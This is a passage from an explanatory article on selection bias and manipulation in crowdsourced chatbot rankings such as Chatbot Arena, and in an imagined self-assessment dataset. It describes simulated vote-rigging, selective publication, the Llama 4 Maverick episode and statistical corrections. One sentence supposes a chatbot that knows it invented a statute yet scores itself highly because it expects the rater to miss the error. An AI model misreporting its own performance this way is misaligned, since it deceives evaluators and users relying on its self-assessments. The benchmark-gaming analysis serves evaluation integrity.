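Reweighting also doesn't affect how much data developers receive. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Private variants add to a company's share because each one receives prompts of its own.

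To test whether this data is valuable, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model on different mixtures of training data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
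| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's widely quoted 112% gain. Arena reasonably objects that an AI model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people on Arena would prefer the trained models. But it does suggest that a developer can improve a model's results on prompts like Arena's without improving its results on other tests, and that companies with more of the data have more opportunity to do so.

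### Retired models

Arena had officially listed 47 models as retired when Singh and colleagues examined its code. But in March and April 2025, 205 of its 243 public models appeared in an average of ten or fewer battles, and the researchers call these silently retired. The two groups must overlap, because they add up to more than 243. Some of the 205 may also have had few battles because Arena favours new and highly ranked models. Through official or silent retirement, 80% of proprietary models had become inactive, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

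Removing a model from the voting can distort the scores of the models that remain. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one set of ratings describes all the battles, but the mix of prompts on Arena changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed in 2023 would have gained little from that skill.

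Suppose model B beats model D in 90% of battles on one kind of prompt but only 20% on another. If visitors ask equal numbers of both, B wins 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale. If Arena retires D while nearly all the prompts are of the first kind, B's recorded win rate is about 90%, a lead of about 380 points. B then gets too much credit for beating D, which also affects its position relative to other models. Reweighting can't correct the error, because there are no votes on D with the second kind of prompt to reweight.

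Singh and colleagues used these win rates in a simulation with four models. Retiring D halfway through moved B and C up the ranking and A and D down, compared with keeping all four. They invented the win rates and made some reverse sharply between the two kinds of prompt, so the simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking, but not how much it has changed Arena's.

Retirement can also weaken the links between groups of models. If no model in one group has battled a model in another, the votes can't show which group is better, because adding 100 points to every rating in one group would fit them equally well. A few battles between the groups would make a comparison possible but imprecise. If the only link were 25 votes between two equally strong models, one from each group, any comparison between the groups would have a standard error of at least 69 points.

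Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of seven models with too few comparisons linking them, and four ended up in the wrong order. They did not show that Arena's own records had split into unconnected groups of models. Arena still counts old votes after a model is retired and compares new models with many of the current leaders, so a complete split seems unlikely. Weak links between old and new models are more plausible.

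An open self-assessment dataset is less vulnerable to this problem because each chatbot's gap depends on its own sessions, not on its opponents. But removals still change the overall average. Suppose ten chatbots have a mean gap of 12, and two with gaps of 30 are removed after their developers retire them. The mean falls to 7.5, although no chatbot has become better at judging itself.

### A developer that submits its best session

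A developer can publish selectively without building any variants, because one chatbot's gap varies between sessions. Suppose the gap averages +15, with a standard deviation of 10. If the developer runs 20 sessions, pays someone to rate each one, and submits only the session with the gap closest to zero, the submitted gap will typically be about 2 points in size. With 5 sessions it would be about 6, and with 50 it would be less than 1.

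The chosen session may have a small gap because the chatbot behaved unusually well, the chatbot gave itself an unusually modest score, or the rater was generous that day. Having other people rate the same saved session would correct for a generous rating, but not for the developer having picked that session from 20. Finding the chatbot's usual gap would require new sessions, which would average +15.

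Choosing a better session to publish doesn't benefit users, because the next user will have a new conversation with the same chatbot. The whole resulting improvement in the published gap is therefore an error, including the part that came from the chatbot's good behaviour in that session. Arena's main defence of private testing doesn't apply here, because it relies on the developer being able to release the better variant it finds, which benefits everyone who uses the model.

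Volunteers' sessions can dilute the error much as fresh votes do on Arena. Suppose 50 volunteers each submit one unselected session, and the developer adds ten sessions, each picked from 20. The mean gap falls from 15 to just under 13. With 500 volunteers, it would be about 14.7. But if nobody else tests the chatbot, the record contains only the developer's ten sessions, and the published gap is close to zero.

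## How can participants game a dataset that keeps updating?

A developer that wants a small gap between its chatbot's self-rating and the human rating can run 20 sessions and submit the one with the smallest gap, or it can train the chatbot to rate itself differently. If the chatbot gives itself 85 and people give it 60, training it to give itself 60 cuts the gap from 25 to zero without improving its answers. Participants can also manipulate the human rating, for example by testing a specially prepared version of the chatbot, or skew the pool of submissions by adding records that favour one system.

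### Lowering the self-assessment

A self-score of 60 is correct on average, so the change is a real improvement if the maintainers only want to measure average accuracy. But users probably care more about whether a chatbot can tell its good answers from its poor ones. In the invented example below, half of each chatbot's answers are good and half are poor. People rate the good answers 90 and the poor ones 30.

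| Chatbot | Self-score for good answers | Self-score for poor answers | Mean gap | Mean squared gap | Chance of scoring a good answer above a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 85 | 85 | +25 | 1,525 | 50% |
| L | 60 | 60 | 0 | 900 | 50% |
| M | 95 | 45 | +10 | 125 | 100% |

The last column counts a tie as half. L has the best mean gap, but users can't tell from its self-scores which answers to trust. M overrates itself by 10 points, but its self-scores are far more useful.

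The mean squared gap, which is the average of the squares of each session's gap, ranks M first. It equals the square of the mean gap plus the variance of the gaps. For K, that is 625 + 900. Lowering every self-score from 85 to 60 removes the 625, but the 900 remains because the chatbot still gives good and poor answers the same score.

Developers can game these measures too. A chatbot that gives only mediocre answers, all rated 60, and always scores itself 60 has a mean squared gap of zero. A chatbot that gives itself 99 for good answers and 98 for poor ones gets 100% in the last column. Maintainers could expose both tricks by publishing the mean human rating and the mean gap next to the other measures.

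The squared gap also rewards a chatbot for predicting the rater instead of judging its own answer. Suppose the tenancy chatbot could recognise that it had invented a statute, but expected the volunteer not to notice. It would then minimise the expected squared gap by giving itself a high score.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can get a high human rating for a version of a model that the public can't use, as Meta did when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In *llama 4*, the blogger Simon Willison quotes Meta's launch announcement, which reported an Arena Score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That score put the experimental version in second place, but Meta released a different version for download.

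Arena said in a statement on 8 April (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked model to suit human preferences, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what Arena expected. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The article also notes that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But visitors could not tell from the label that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

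The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place on 11 April. Tech Edition and AiNews both report that it ranked below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The votes for the experimental version may all have been sincere. Visitors liked its answers, and presentation seems to have been only part of the reason. When Arena's "style control" adjusted for features such as length and formatting, the model fell only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The score was still misleading because readers would naturally assume it applied to the model Meta had released.

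Developers who submit their own sessions to a self-assessment dataset could use a version of their chatbot with a warmer style or more modest self-scores. This risk is lower if volunteers test the version that everyone uses. Maintainers can also reduce it by accepting only sessions with a publicly available version and repeating some of those sessions.

### Fake votes

Participants can also add dishonest ratings. On Arena, they must first identify the anonymous models. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tried. They then used records of about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who always votes for the chosen model.

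Raising a model near the top of the ranking by one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, depending on the model. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. For example, 381 votes lifted one from 129th to 125th. But the site shows each model only occasionally, so an attacker would have needed about 206,000 conversations to cast the 3,127 votes that moved the fifth-ranked model to first.

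An attacker can save effort by also voting on pairs that don't include the chosen model. Arena estimates all the ratings together, so a vote against a close rival can help the chosen model overtake it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using a similar set of past votes. When the attacker knew every model's identity and cast 20,000 votes, the chosen models rose by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only on pairs that included them. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where software had to guess the identities, the average gain was roughly 3 to 5 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

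Both teams simulated their attacks without touching the live site, and both warned Arena in 2024. Arena said in the first team's paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already had some protection against bots and was adding more, including logins. The simulations show what an attacker could do if these defences failed.

Min and colleagues tested several ways of catching false votes. Suspending users who repeated the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught cruder attackers, but those who mixed in some ordinary votes mostly escaped it and kept most of their gain. When the researchers discarded votes for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning based on past results, the attacker still gained 6 or 7 places.

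Discarding surprising votes also removes honest votes. If model A really beats model B in 75% of battles, this filter would throw out every new vote for B, and A would appear to win every time.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed showing each user a slightly altered ranking. An attacker who copied the altered ranking to look like an ordinary voter would then reveal the attack. Altering the ranking more made attackers easier to catch but made the published ranking less accurate for everyone else.

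### When a few records decide the result

The order of the top models can depend on very few votes, even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of real votes whose removal would change a ranking. In one Arena dataset, they found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, and confirmed this by recalculating the ranking without those votes.

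In the two votes, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results like these change ratings more in the Bradley-Terry model. If a model should beat an opponent 95% of the time, losing to that opponent lowers its rating nearly twice as much as losing to an equal opponent.

This result concerns the worst possible choice of votes to remove, so it doesn't mean that removing two random votes would change the winner. The same kind of analysis found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team, so the problem isn't unique to AI rankings. The two GPT-4 models were probably too close for the data to separate. MT-bench, a smaller comparison with 80 prepared questions and expert raters, was much more stable, and the researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader. Its questions and raters may explain this, but it also compared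 only six models, which may have been further apart.

A single record has little influence on a mean gap unless the dataset is small. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 honest records with a mean gap of 15. Someone who wants to lower the mean to 10 could add 100 false records with a gap of −40, which would look suspicious, or 500 with a gap of zero, which might not. If the chatbot had only 20 honest records with the same mean, 10 false ones with a gap of zero would be enough.

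False records are also easier to create in an open self-assessment dataset than on Arena. A contributor knows which chatbot she is rating, so she doesn't need software to identify it. If the maintainers don't ask for a transcript, she can make up both scores.

### Honest ratings of carefully chosen sessions

Participants can game the dataset without submitting false ratings. Suppose a chatbot has a mean gap of 5 on recipes and 30 on tenancy law, with 50 records on each, so its overall mean gap is 17.5. If the chatbot's supporters add 100 honest sessions about recipes, the overall mean falls to about 11.

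In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated the same tactic on about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added as many as 10,000 battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian. As few as 500 extra prompts could change a model's rank.

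These gains may be overestimated. The researchers added copies of existing battles and included any language with at least 20 battles. A model might have done well in so few battles partly by luck, and copying them would amplify the effect of that luck. The model might have done worse on new Hungarian prompts. But the tactic also produced gains of up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics instead of language.

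Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that participants gain little by flooding the site with one kind of prompt. In the recipe example, the mean would stay at 17.5 however many recipe sessions arrived. But someone has to choose the groups, and equal weights may not match the target population. If people ask about recipes ten times as often as tenancy law, the equally weighted mean won't reflect a typical user's experience.

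Developers can also affect a ranking by adding models. In the same study, adding ten copies of a suitable rival moved models up by as many as 15 places, though most gained between 1 and 7. The best rival to copy is one that usually loses to the model being promoted but beats its competitors. Adding copies and then choosing favourable prompts raised one model by 45 places. The researchers also tested a form of the Bradley-Terry model that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from copies alone from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

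A developer can also enter copies of its own model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, ran simulations based on Arena's January 2026 rankings, and some models rose seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger when each pair of models had few votes, probably because a developer with several copies has more chances of a lucky score. In a self-assessment dataset, copies would distort only averages over all chatbots.

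Larger datasets are harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker must add rises roughly in proportion to the number already there. An attack that takes 10,000 votes in their dataset would take about 500,000 on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million. Smaller rankings, such as those for coding or search, are easier to manipulate, and an open self-assessment dataset may have only a few hundred records.

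### Learning from repeated feedback

When maintainers publish a new figure after every submission, participants can use it to guide their next attempt. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in machine learning competitions, where the organiser keeps the answers to a fixed set of questions secret and participants submit predictions as often as they are allowed.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits many sets of random answers. About half the sets will score slightly above 50% by luck. If she keeps those and takes the most common answer to each question, the combined submission will score well above 50%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation in which 1,000 random submissions raised the score to about 80%. The participant has learned something about the answers to these questions, but she would still get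 about half right on new ones.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to limit what participants learn. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's best published score by more than a set margin. It then rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured accuracy | Accuracy to beat | Published score |
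|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | none | 70% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 71% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 72% | 71% |

After the second and third submissions, the participant sees the same 70% and can't tell which was better. The published score can rise at most 100 times, even if she submits a million predictions, so she gets very little information to build on.

Blum and Hardt proved a limit on the resulting error. With *k* submissions and *n* test questions, the published score is very likely to stay within a distance of the best true score that is proportional to

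(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

This limit depends on the logarithm of *k*, the number of submissions, so extra submissions raise it only slightly. With 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by about 11%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the random-guessing attack grows with the square root of *k*, so the same increase in submissions could make the error ten times as large.

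The protection reduces precision. Zheng calculates that a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 1,000 test questions, and a margin of one point about a million. Blum and Hardt applied a version of the algorithm that sets its own margin to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition. The ranking hardly changed, but participants had done little overfitting, meaning their models were not noticeably tuned to the public questions. The algorithm therefore did no harm there, but its main demonstrated benefit is against a deliberate attack.

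The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. Zheng shows that the limit on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so the limit could be ten times as loose for someone with 1,000 accounts. If a participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder publishes every score, as an ordinary leaderboard would.

The Ladder is less useful for an open self-assessment dataset than for a competition. It can't detect whether a contributor invented a record, picked an easy topic or asked a friend to do the rating. It also publishes only the best score so far, so a chatbot that became worse at judging itself after an update would keep its old score.

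The Ladder also would not stop a developer from lowering the self-scores. A developer that sees a published gap of 25 can subtract 25 from every self-score and reach zero on the next attempt, which would pass any reasonable margin for improvement. ACAT gives similar help by telling participants about earlier results. If the maintainers publish a gap for each topic, the developer can correct each one separately. The Ladder would be more useful if the maintainers kept a fixed set of answers with secret human ratings and asked chatbots to predict those ratings.

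### Defences and the people they exclude

Identity checks make extra accounts more expensive, and a limit on conversations per account means an attacker needs more of them. With a limit of 50, the 206,000 conversations in the earlier simulation would require 4,120 accounts, which the attacker could open almost for free if there were no identity checks. But neither measure would much hinder someone who needs only ten false records to change a chatbot's gap.

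Identity checks can reduce gaming but increase selection bias, because they may also keep honest people away. Huang, Nasr and colleagues note that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Someone who works for an AI company might stop reporting problems with its chatbot, and a person without an accepted phone number or online account couldn't take part.

Submission limits mainly affect heavy users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary users' habits, such as the median number of queries, but a limit at the median would restrict nearly half of honest users. Such a limit suits a dataset about the general public better than one about heavy users.

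Hiding the test questions prevents developers from preparing their chatbots for the exact wording. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, uses part of its test data for the public ranking and saves the rest for the final ranking. In the photo competition, it saved 8,400 of 12,000 items. Chatbot questions are harder to keep secret, because a developer that runs its own chatbot receives each question as soon as someone asks it. Maintainers would therefore have to keep writing new questions, and they might not manage this in less common languages. Volunteers would also lose the freedom to test what matters to them, and outside researchers couldn't check the questions until the maintainers released them.

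Maintainers can make it harder to arrange a favourable rating by sending each saved session to a randomly chosen rater. Suppose a developer controls 50 of 1,000 equally active raters, and each adds 30 points to its chatbot's rating. If those raters could choose their sessions, they could raise every rating of the developer's submissions by 30 points, but with random assignment they raise the average by only 1.5. The rater should not see the chatbot's name or self-score, since either could influence the rating. But the volunteer with the tenancy question may not want a stranger to read about her dispute with her landlord, and a session in Welsh about pension law may have no qualified rater. Random assignment would then leave out private and specialised conversations, where a chatbot's errors may matter most.

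Publishing results monthly gives participants 12 chances a year to adjust to the figures, instead of one after every submission. It also gives maintainers time to look for groups of similar records before their effect is published. However, a developer needs to see the gap between its chatbot's self-scores and the human ratings only once to correct the self-scores, and it can avoid the wait by paying its own raters. The delay burdens developers less than it does people choosing a newly released chatbot, who would have no result for the first few weeks, and volunteers who lose interest when their sessions don't appear.

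## Can selection bias be corrected afterwards?

Maintainers can sometimes correct selection bias in existing data, but only with information from outside the dataset. The earlier example of 10,000 sessions shows what each method requires. Contributors submit 2% of the 5,000 sessions with no gap and 6% of the 5,000 with a gap of 20, so their 400 records have a mean gap of 15 instead of the true 10.

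### Weighting by submission rate

If the maintainers knew both submission rates, they could recover the true mean with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each record by 1 divided by its submission rate. Each of the 100 records with no gap represents 50 sessions, and each of the 300 with a gap of 20 represents about 16.7. Each group therefore represents 5,000 sessions, and the weighted mean gap is 10.

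The organisers of a random survey know how likely they were to select each person. When people volunteer, analysts have to estimate how likely each person was to take part. According to *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), this requires the volunteers' records plus either totals for the whole population or a random sample that records the same characteristics. The maintainers of a self-assessment dataset might, for instance, find out how many sessions people ran with each developer's chatbots. In the table below, developers A and B have the same mix of sessions, but contributors submit sessions with B's chatbots three times as often as sessions with A's.

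| Developer | Sessions run | Records with gap 0 | Records with gap 20 | Submission rate | Mean gap in records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 25 | 75 | 2% | 15 |
| B | 5,000 | 75 | 225 | 6% | 15 |

Weighting by developer triples the influence of A's records relative to B's, but the estimate stays at 15 because each developer's records average 15.

Weighting works only if submission is unrelated to the gap within each group. *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020) states this assumption more generally: volunteering must be uncorrelated with the outcome once analysts account for the characteristics they have recorded. The assumption would hold here if every recipe session had a gap of 0, every tenancy session had a gap of 20, and contributors submitted more tenancy sessions. Weighting by topic would then give an average gap of 10.

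Weighting by a characteristic that is only loosely related to the gap removes part of the bias. Suppose 80% of sessions on hard topics and 20% of sessions on easy topics have a gap of 20, and each group has 5,000 sessions. At the original submission rates, the average gap in the records is about 18.5 for hard topics and 8.6 for easy ones. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the estimate from 15 to 13.5.

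Reweighting also requires every session to have some chance of entering the dataset, a condition that *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) states. If nobody ever submits conversations about grief, there are no such records to weight more heavily.

Standard regression can miss complicated patterns in who takes part. To capture them, Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, estimate participation rates by combining many small decision trees. Their method could detect that contributors favour long conversations about law with one particular chatbot, but it could not account for a motive that the recorded characteristics don't reflect.

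Such motives can matter a lot. In *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues studied a Norwegian survey about how the COVID-19 lockdown affected work. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults and could look up everyone's employment in official records, including the 53% who didn't respond. Respondents and non-respondents had substantially different work histories, and adjusting for many background characteristics did little to reduce the differences. Some common weighting methods made the bias worse.

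Maintainers who have good weights can use them to publish a corrected subset. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) describes drawing records from a large, biased dataset with probabilities proportional to their weights. In the example, the maintainers could keep all 100 records with no gap and a random 100 of the other 300. Researchers could then analyse the subset without weights, but would have half as many records.

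### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate averages when participation depends on the outcome itself. Heckman, in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied it to women's labour supply. The method models the outcome and the decision to participate together. In a simple version for self-assessments, with no background characteristics,

gap = *a* + *u*

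willingness to submit = *c* + *kw* + *v*

and a contributor submits if her willingness is at least zero. Here *a* is the true mean gap, and *u* is the amount by which a session's gap differs from it. The constant *c* sets the usual submission rate, *w* is 1 if the contributor received a reminder and 0 if she didn't, *k* is the reminder's effect, and *v* covers everything else that affects her decision. If *u* and *v* are positively correlated, contributors favour sessions with large gaps.

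The model treats *v* as bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. The mean gap among submitted sessions is then

*a* + *b* × λ

where *b* measures the strength of the selection and λ (lambda) is the average of *v* among people who submit. Lambda depends only on the submission rate. It is about 2.154 when 4% submit, 1.985 when 6% submit, and zero when everyone does.

Without reminders, the maintainers have one equation, 15 = *a* + 2.154*b*, and two unknowns. Suppose they send reminders after a random half of the sessions, and these raise the submission rate from 4% to 6%. If the records from reminded contributors have a mean of 14.6, the second equation is 14.6 = *a* + 1.985*b*. Solving the two equations gives a value of about 10 for *a*, the true mean.

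Small errors in the means can change the estimate a lot. If the second mean were 14.0 instead of 14.6, the estimated true mean would be about 2. With 200 records from people who got no reminder and 300 from people who did, each mean has a margin of error of about 1 point, so the maintainers couldn't tell a mean of 14.0 from one of 14.6.

Statisticians call the reminder an instrument, a factor that affects whether someone participates but not the outcome. Castell and Sillard (2021), in *The Treatment of Endogenous Selection Bias in Household Surveys by Heckman Model*, warn that without one the calculation is likely to fail. They recommend creating one by randomly giving some people a financial incentive or extra encouragement. For a self-assessment dataset, the maintainers should send invitations at random after both scores are final, because an earlier invitation could change how people test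 or rate the chatbot. The maintainers also need to count the sessions that contributors didn't submit.

Castell and Sillard explain that the invitation must not deter anyone who would submit without it. Asking one group to respond by phone and another online would break this rule, since some people would use only one of the two. Offering everyone the online form, and a random group the phone option too, would satisfy it.

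Invitations may also have too little effect to be useful. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examined a survey that had randomly varied its advance postcard, title, question order and the visibility of a cash incentive. Together these had no clear effect on who responded. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), incentives and two reminders did raise the response rate, from 1.9% to about 4.5%. But more than 95% of people still didn't respond, and the model has to estimate their answers from the small group that the encouragement persuaded.

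The Norwegian survey allows a direct test of correction, because Dutz and colleagues knew the population's true employment rate. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job. Among people who responded without being offered money, 63% did. Heckman's model, using randomly assigned payments as the instrument, gave an estimate of 83%, which made the error more than four times as large.

Dutz and colleagues found that payments attracted people who were more likely to have been employed, while reminder emails attracted people who were less likely to have been. Some non-respondents had probably seen the invitation and declined, while others had never noticed it. The standard model places everyone on a single scale of willingness to respond. This plausibly explains why applying it to the effect of the payments led to the wrong conclusion that most non-respondents had jobs. The researchers'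 own model separates the two groups and came closer to the truth, but they designed it after seeing the other methods fail on the same survey, so it still needs testing elsewhere.

An open dataset could have the same problem. Volunteers who are too busy to answer an invitation may have ordinary sessions, while people who have never heard of the dataset may use chatbots for quite different things.

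Random invitations are still useful for detecting selection bias. Because they are assigned by chance, the invited and uninvited groups should have the same average gap across all their sessions. A clear difference between their submitted records is therefore evidence that submission depends on the gap. In Norway, 32% of the people who took part only because of a payment had lost their job or been furloughed, compared with 3% of those who took part without one. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, immigrant status or education, so weighting by those characteristics would not have corrected the bias.

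### Worst-case bounds

Maintainers can also calculate how low or high the true mean could be, without estimating the missing gaps. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in the late 1980s. In the example, the 4% of sessions that contributors submitted have a mean of 15. The overall mean would be lowest if all the other sessions had a gap of 0, which gives 0.04 × 15 = 0.6. It would be highest if they all had a gap of 20, which gives 0.6 + 0.96 × 20 = 19.8.

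This range is already optimistic because it assumes every gap is between 0 and 20. When both scores run from 0 to 100, a gap can be anywhere from −100 to 100, and the bounds become −95.4 and 96.6.

Election polls have the same problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a summer 2024 poll in which about 1.4% of the voters called had responded. The usual method put Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote at 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the result was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

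Stronger assumptions produce narrower ranges. If non-respondents' support for Trump was between 30% and 70%, the margin of error fell to 19.7 points. If it was 0 to 10 points lower than respondents' support, the estimate was 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1. Dominitz and Manski also show that weighting by background characteristics does not narrow the range unless the pollster knows something about how non-respondents with those characteristics would vote.

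For a self-assessment dataset, a natural assumption is a limit on ρ, the correlation between a session's gap and whether it is in the dataset. In the example, the error is ρ × 4.9 × σ. If every gap is between 0 and 20, the standard deviation σ is at most 10, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of at most about half a point. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) instead limits how far the average of the missing values can be from the average of the observed ones, which may be easier to explain. The table shows the effect of each kind of limit for gaps in this 0 to 20 range.

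| Additional assumption | Possible true mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 to 19.8 |
| Missing sessions average within 6 points of submitted ones | 9.2 to 19.8 |
| ρ is between −0.15 and 0.15 | 7.7 to 19.8 |
| ρ is between 0 and 0.15 | 7.7 to 15 |
| ρ is between −0.05 and 0.05 | 12.6 to 17.4 |

The last range is among the narrowest, but it excludes the true mean of 10 because the actual correlation is about 0.10. Maintainers therefore need evidence for any limit they choose. The correlations of around 0.005 from election surveys would be a poor basis, since they would give a range of about 14.8 to 15.2.

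The best evidence for a correction would come from earlier comparisons between the same dataset and a reliable figure. Chooi tried this with election surveys, using the average correlation from the 2016 survey to correct the 2024 estimates of Trump's vote share in each state. The typical error fell from 13 percentage points to 5. He notes that this probably worked because the bias was similar in both years, and that it might fail if the survey changed its methods. An open dataset's contributors could change within weeks, so last year's correlation may not apply to this month's records.

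### A small reference sample

Random selection makes the correlation small without any assumption about contributors. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that in a random sample, the typical size of the correlation is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the population size. For 10,000 sessions, that is about 0.01, a tenth of the correlation among the volunteers' records.

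If the maintainers randomly chose 100 of the 10,000 sessions and obtained both scores for each, the 95% interval would extend about 2 points on either side of the sample mean. The mean of the 400 submissions is off by 5 points. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) points out that researchers can draw conclusions directly from a random sample that records the outcome. They don't need the volunteers' data to estimate the mean, though that data may still contain unusual failures that a sample of 100 would miss.

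The reference sample also shows how biased the submissions are. If its mean is 10, plus or minus 2, the submissions are between 3 and 7 points too high, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.06 to 0.14. The maintainers could use that range as a provisional limit until they draw the next sample.

Random selection usually starts from a list, and nobody has a list of all sessions. If people run the test through the maintainers' website, the software can create one by numbering each session as it starts. It can then select, say, one session in a hundred before either score exists and ask the user's permission to include it whatever the result. This covers only sessions on that website, so people who copy the prompt into another chat window would still be missing.

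For other target populations, the maintainers would have to create new sessions. To describe the models on the market, they could list them, choose some at random, pair those with randomly chosen questions and pay people to rate the answers. To describe the public's conversations, they could recruit people at random by post, as Ipsos did for its vaccine survey, and ask them to run the test after an ordinary conversation. Either method costs more per session than waiting for volunteers, but 100 sessions may be affordable.

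Some of the chosen sessions will end without both scores. Replacing them with others would bring back selection bias, because a chatbot may refuse to rate itself most often on sensitive topics, where its gap may also be unusual. Suppose 12 of the 100 sessions fail in this way and the other 88 have a mean gap of 10. If gaps range from 0 to 20, the mean for all 100 is between 8.8 and 11.2, before allowing for random error. These bounds are narrow because only 12% of the gaps are missing.

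The right correction also depends on why the session failed. If a rater gives up, a second person can rate the saved session. If the connection drops, the maintainers can retry a preset number of times. If a chatbot refuses to score itself, there is no score to recover, so it makes more sense to report the refusal rate separately and limit the mean to sessions in which the chatbot gave a score.

### Choosing a panel from volunteers

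Maintainers who can't recruit people at random can choose a more balanced group from their volunteers. One way is sortition, or selection by lottery, which citizens' assemblies also use to choose their members. Organisers set quotas, such as equal numbers of men and women, and draw a panel that meets them. Suppose a pool has 90 people under 35 and 10 older people, and a panel of ten needs five from each group. Each younger person then has a 5.6% chance of selection, compared with 50% for each older person.

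Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested sortition, or selection by lottery, in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI models that includes people's ratings and demographic details. From 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145, with quotas to match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The lottery made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as the quotas allowed. The researchers then trained copies of a Llama model on different sets of ratings and had GPT-5.2 compare the results using 75 principles that a separate group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

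The copy trained on the panel's ratings beat the copy trained on everyone's in 61.8% of comparisons, with only a tenth as much data. The researchers also trained a copy on all the ratings, but weighted each person's ratings by their chance of selection. They used the chance itself, not its inverse, because the lottery already gives people from underrepresented groups a higher chance. The weighted copy beat the unweighted one in only 52% of comparisons.

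This is evidence that a balanced panel can change what a model learns, but it doesn't test whether sortition gives an accurate average rating. The judge was an AI model, and the researchers drew only one panel for the main comparison. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US, so it matched American demographics mostly with people from other countries.

Quotas, like HUMAINE's census weights, balance only the characteristics the organisers chose. A panel with the right mix of ages and religions could still consist of people who enjoy catching chatbots in errors. Maintainers would gain more by assigning the panel random sessions to rate, so that members can't favour sessions with large gaps.

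### Data that keep changing

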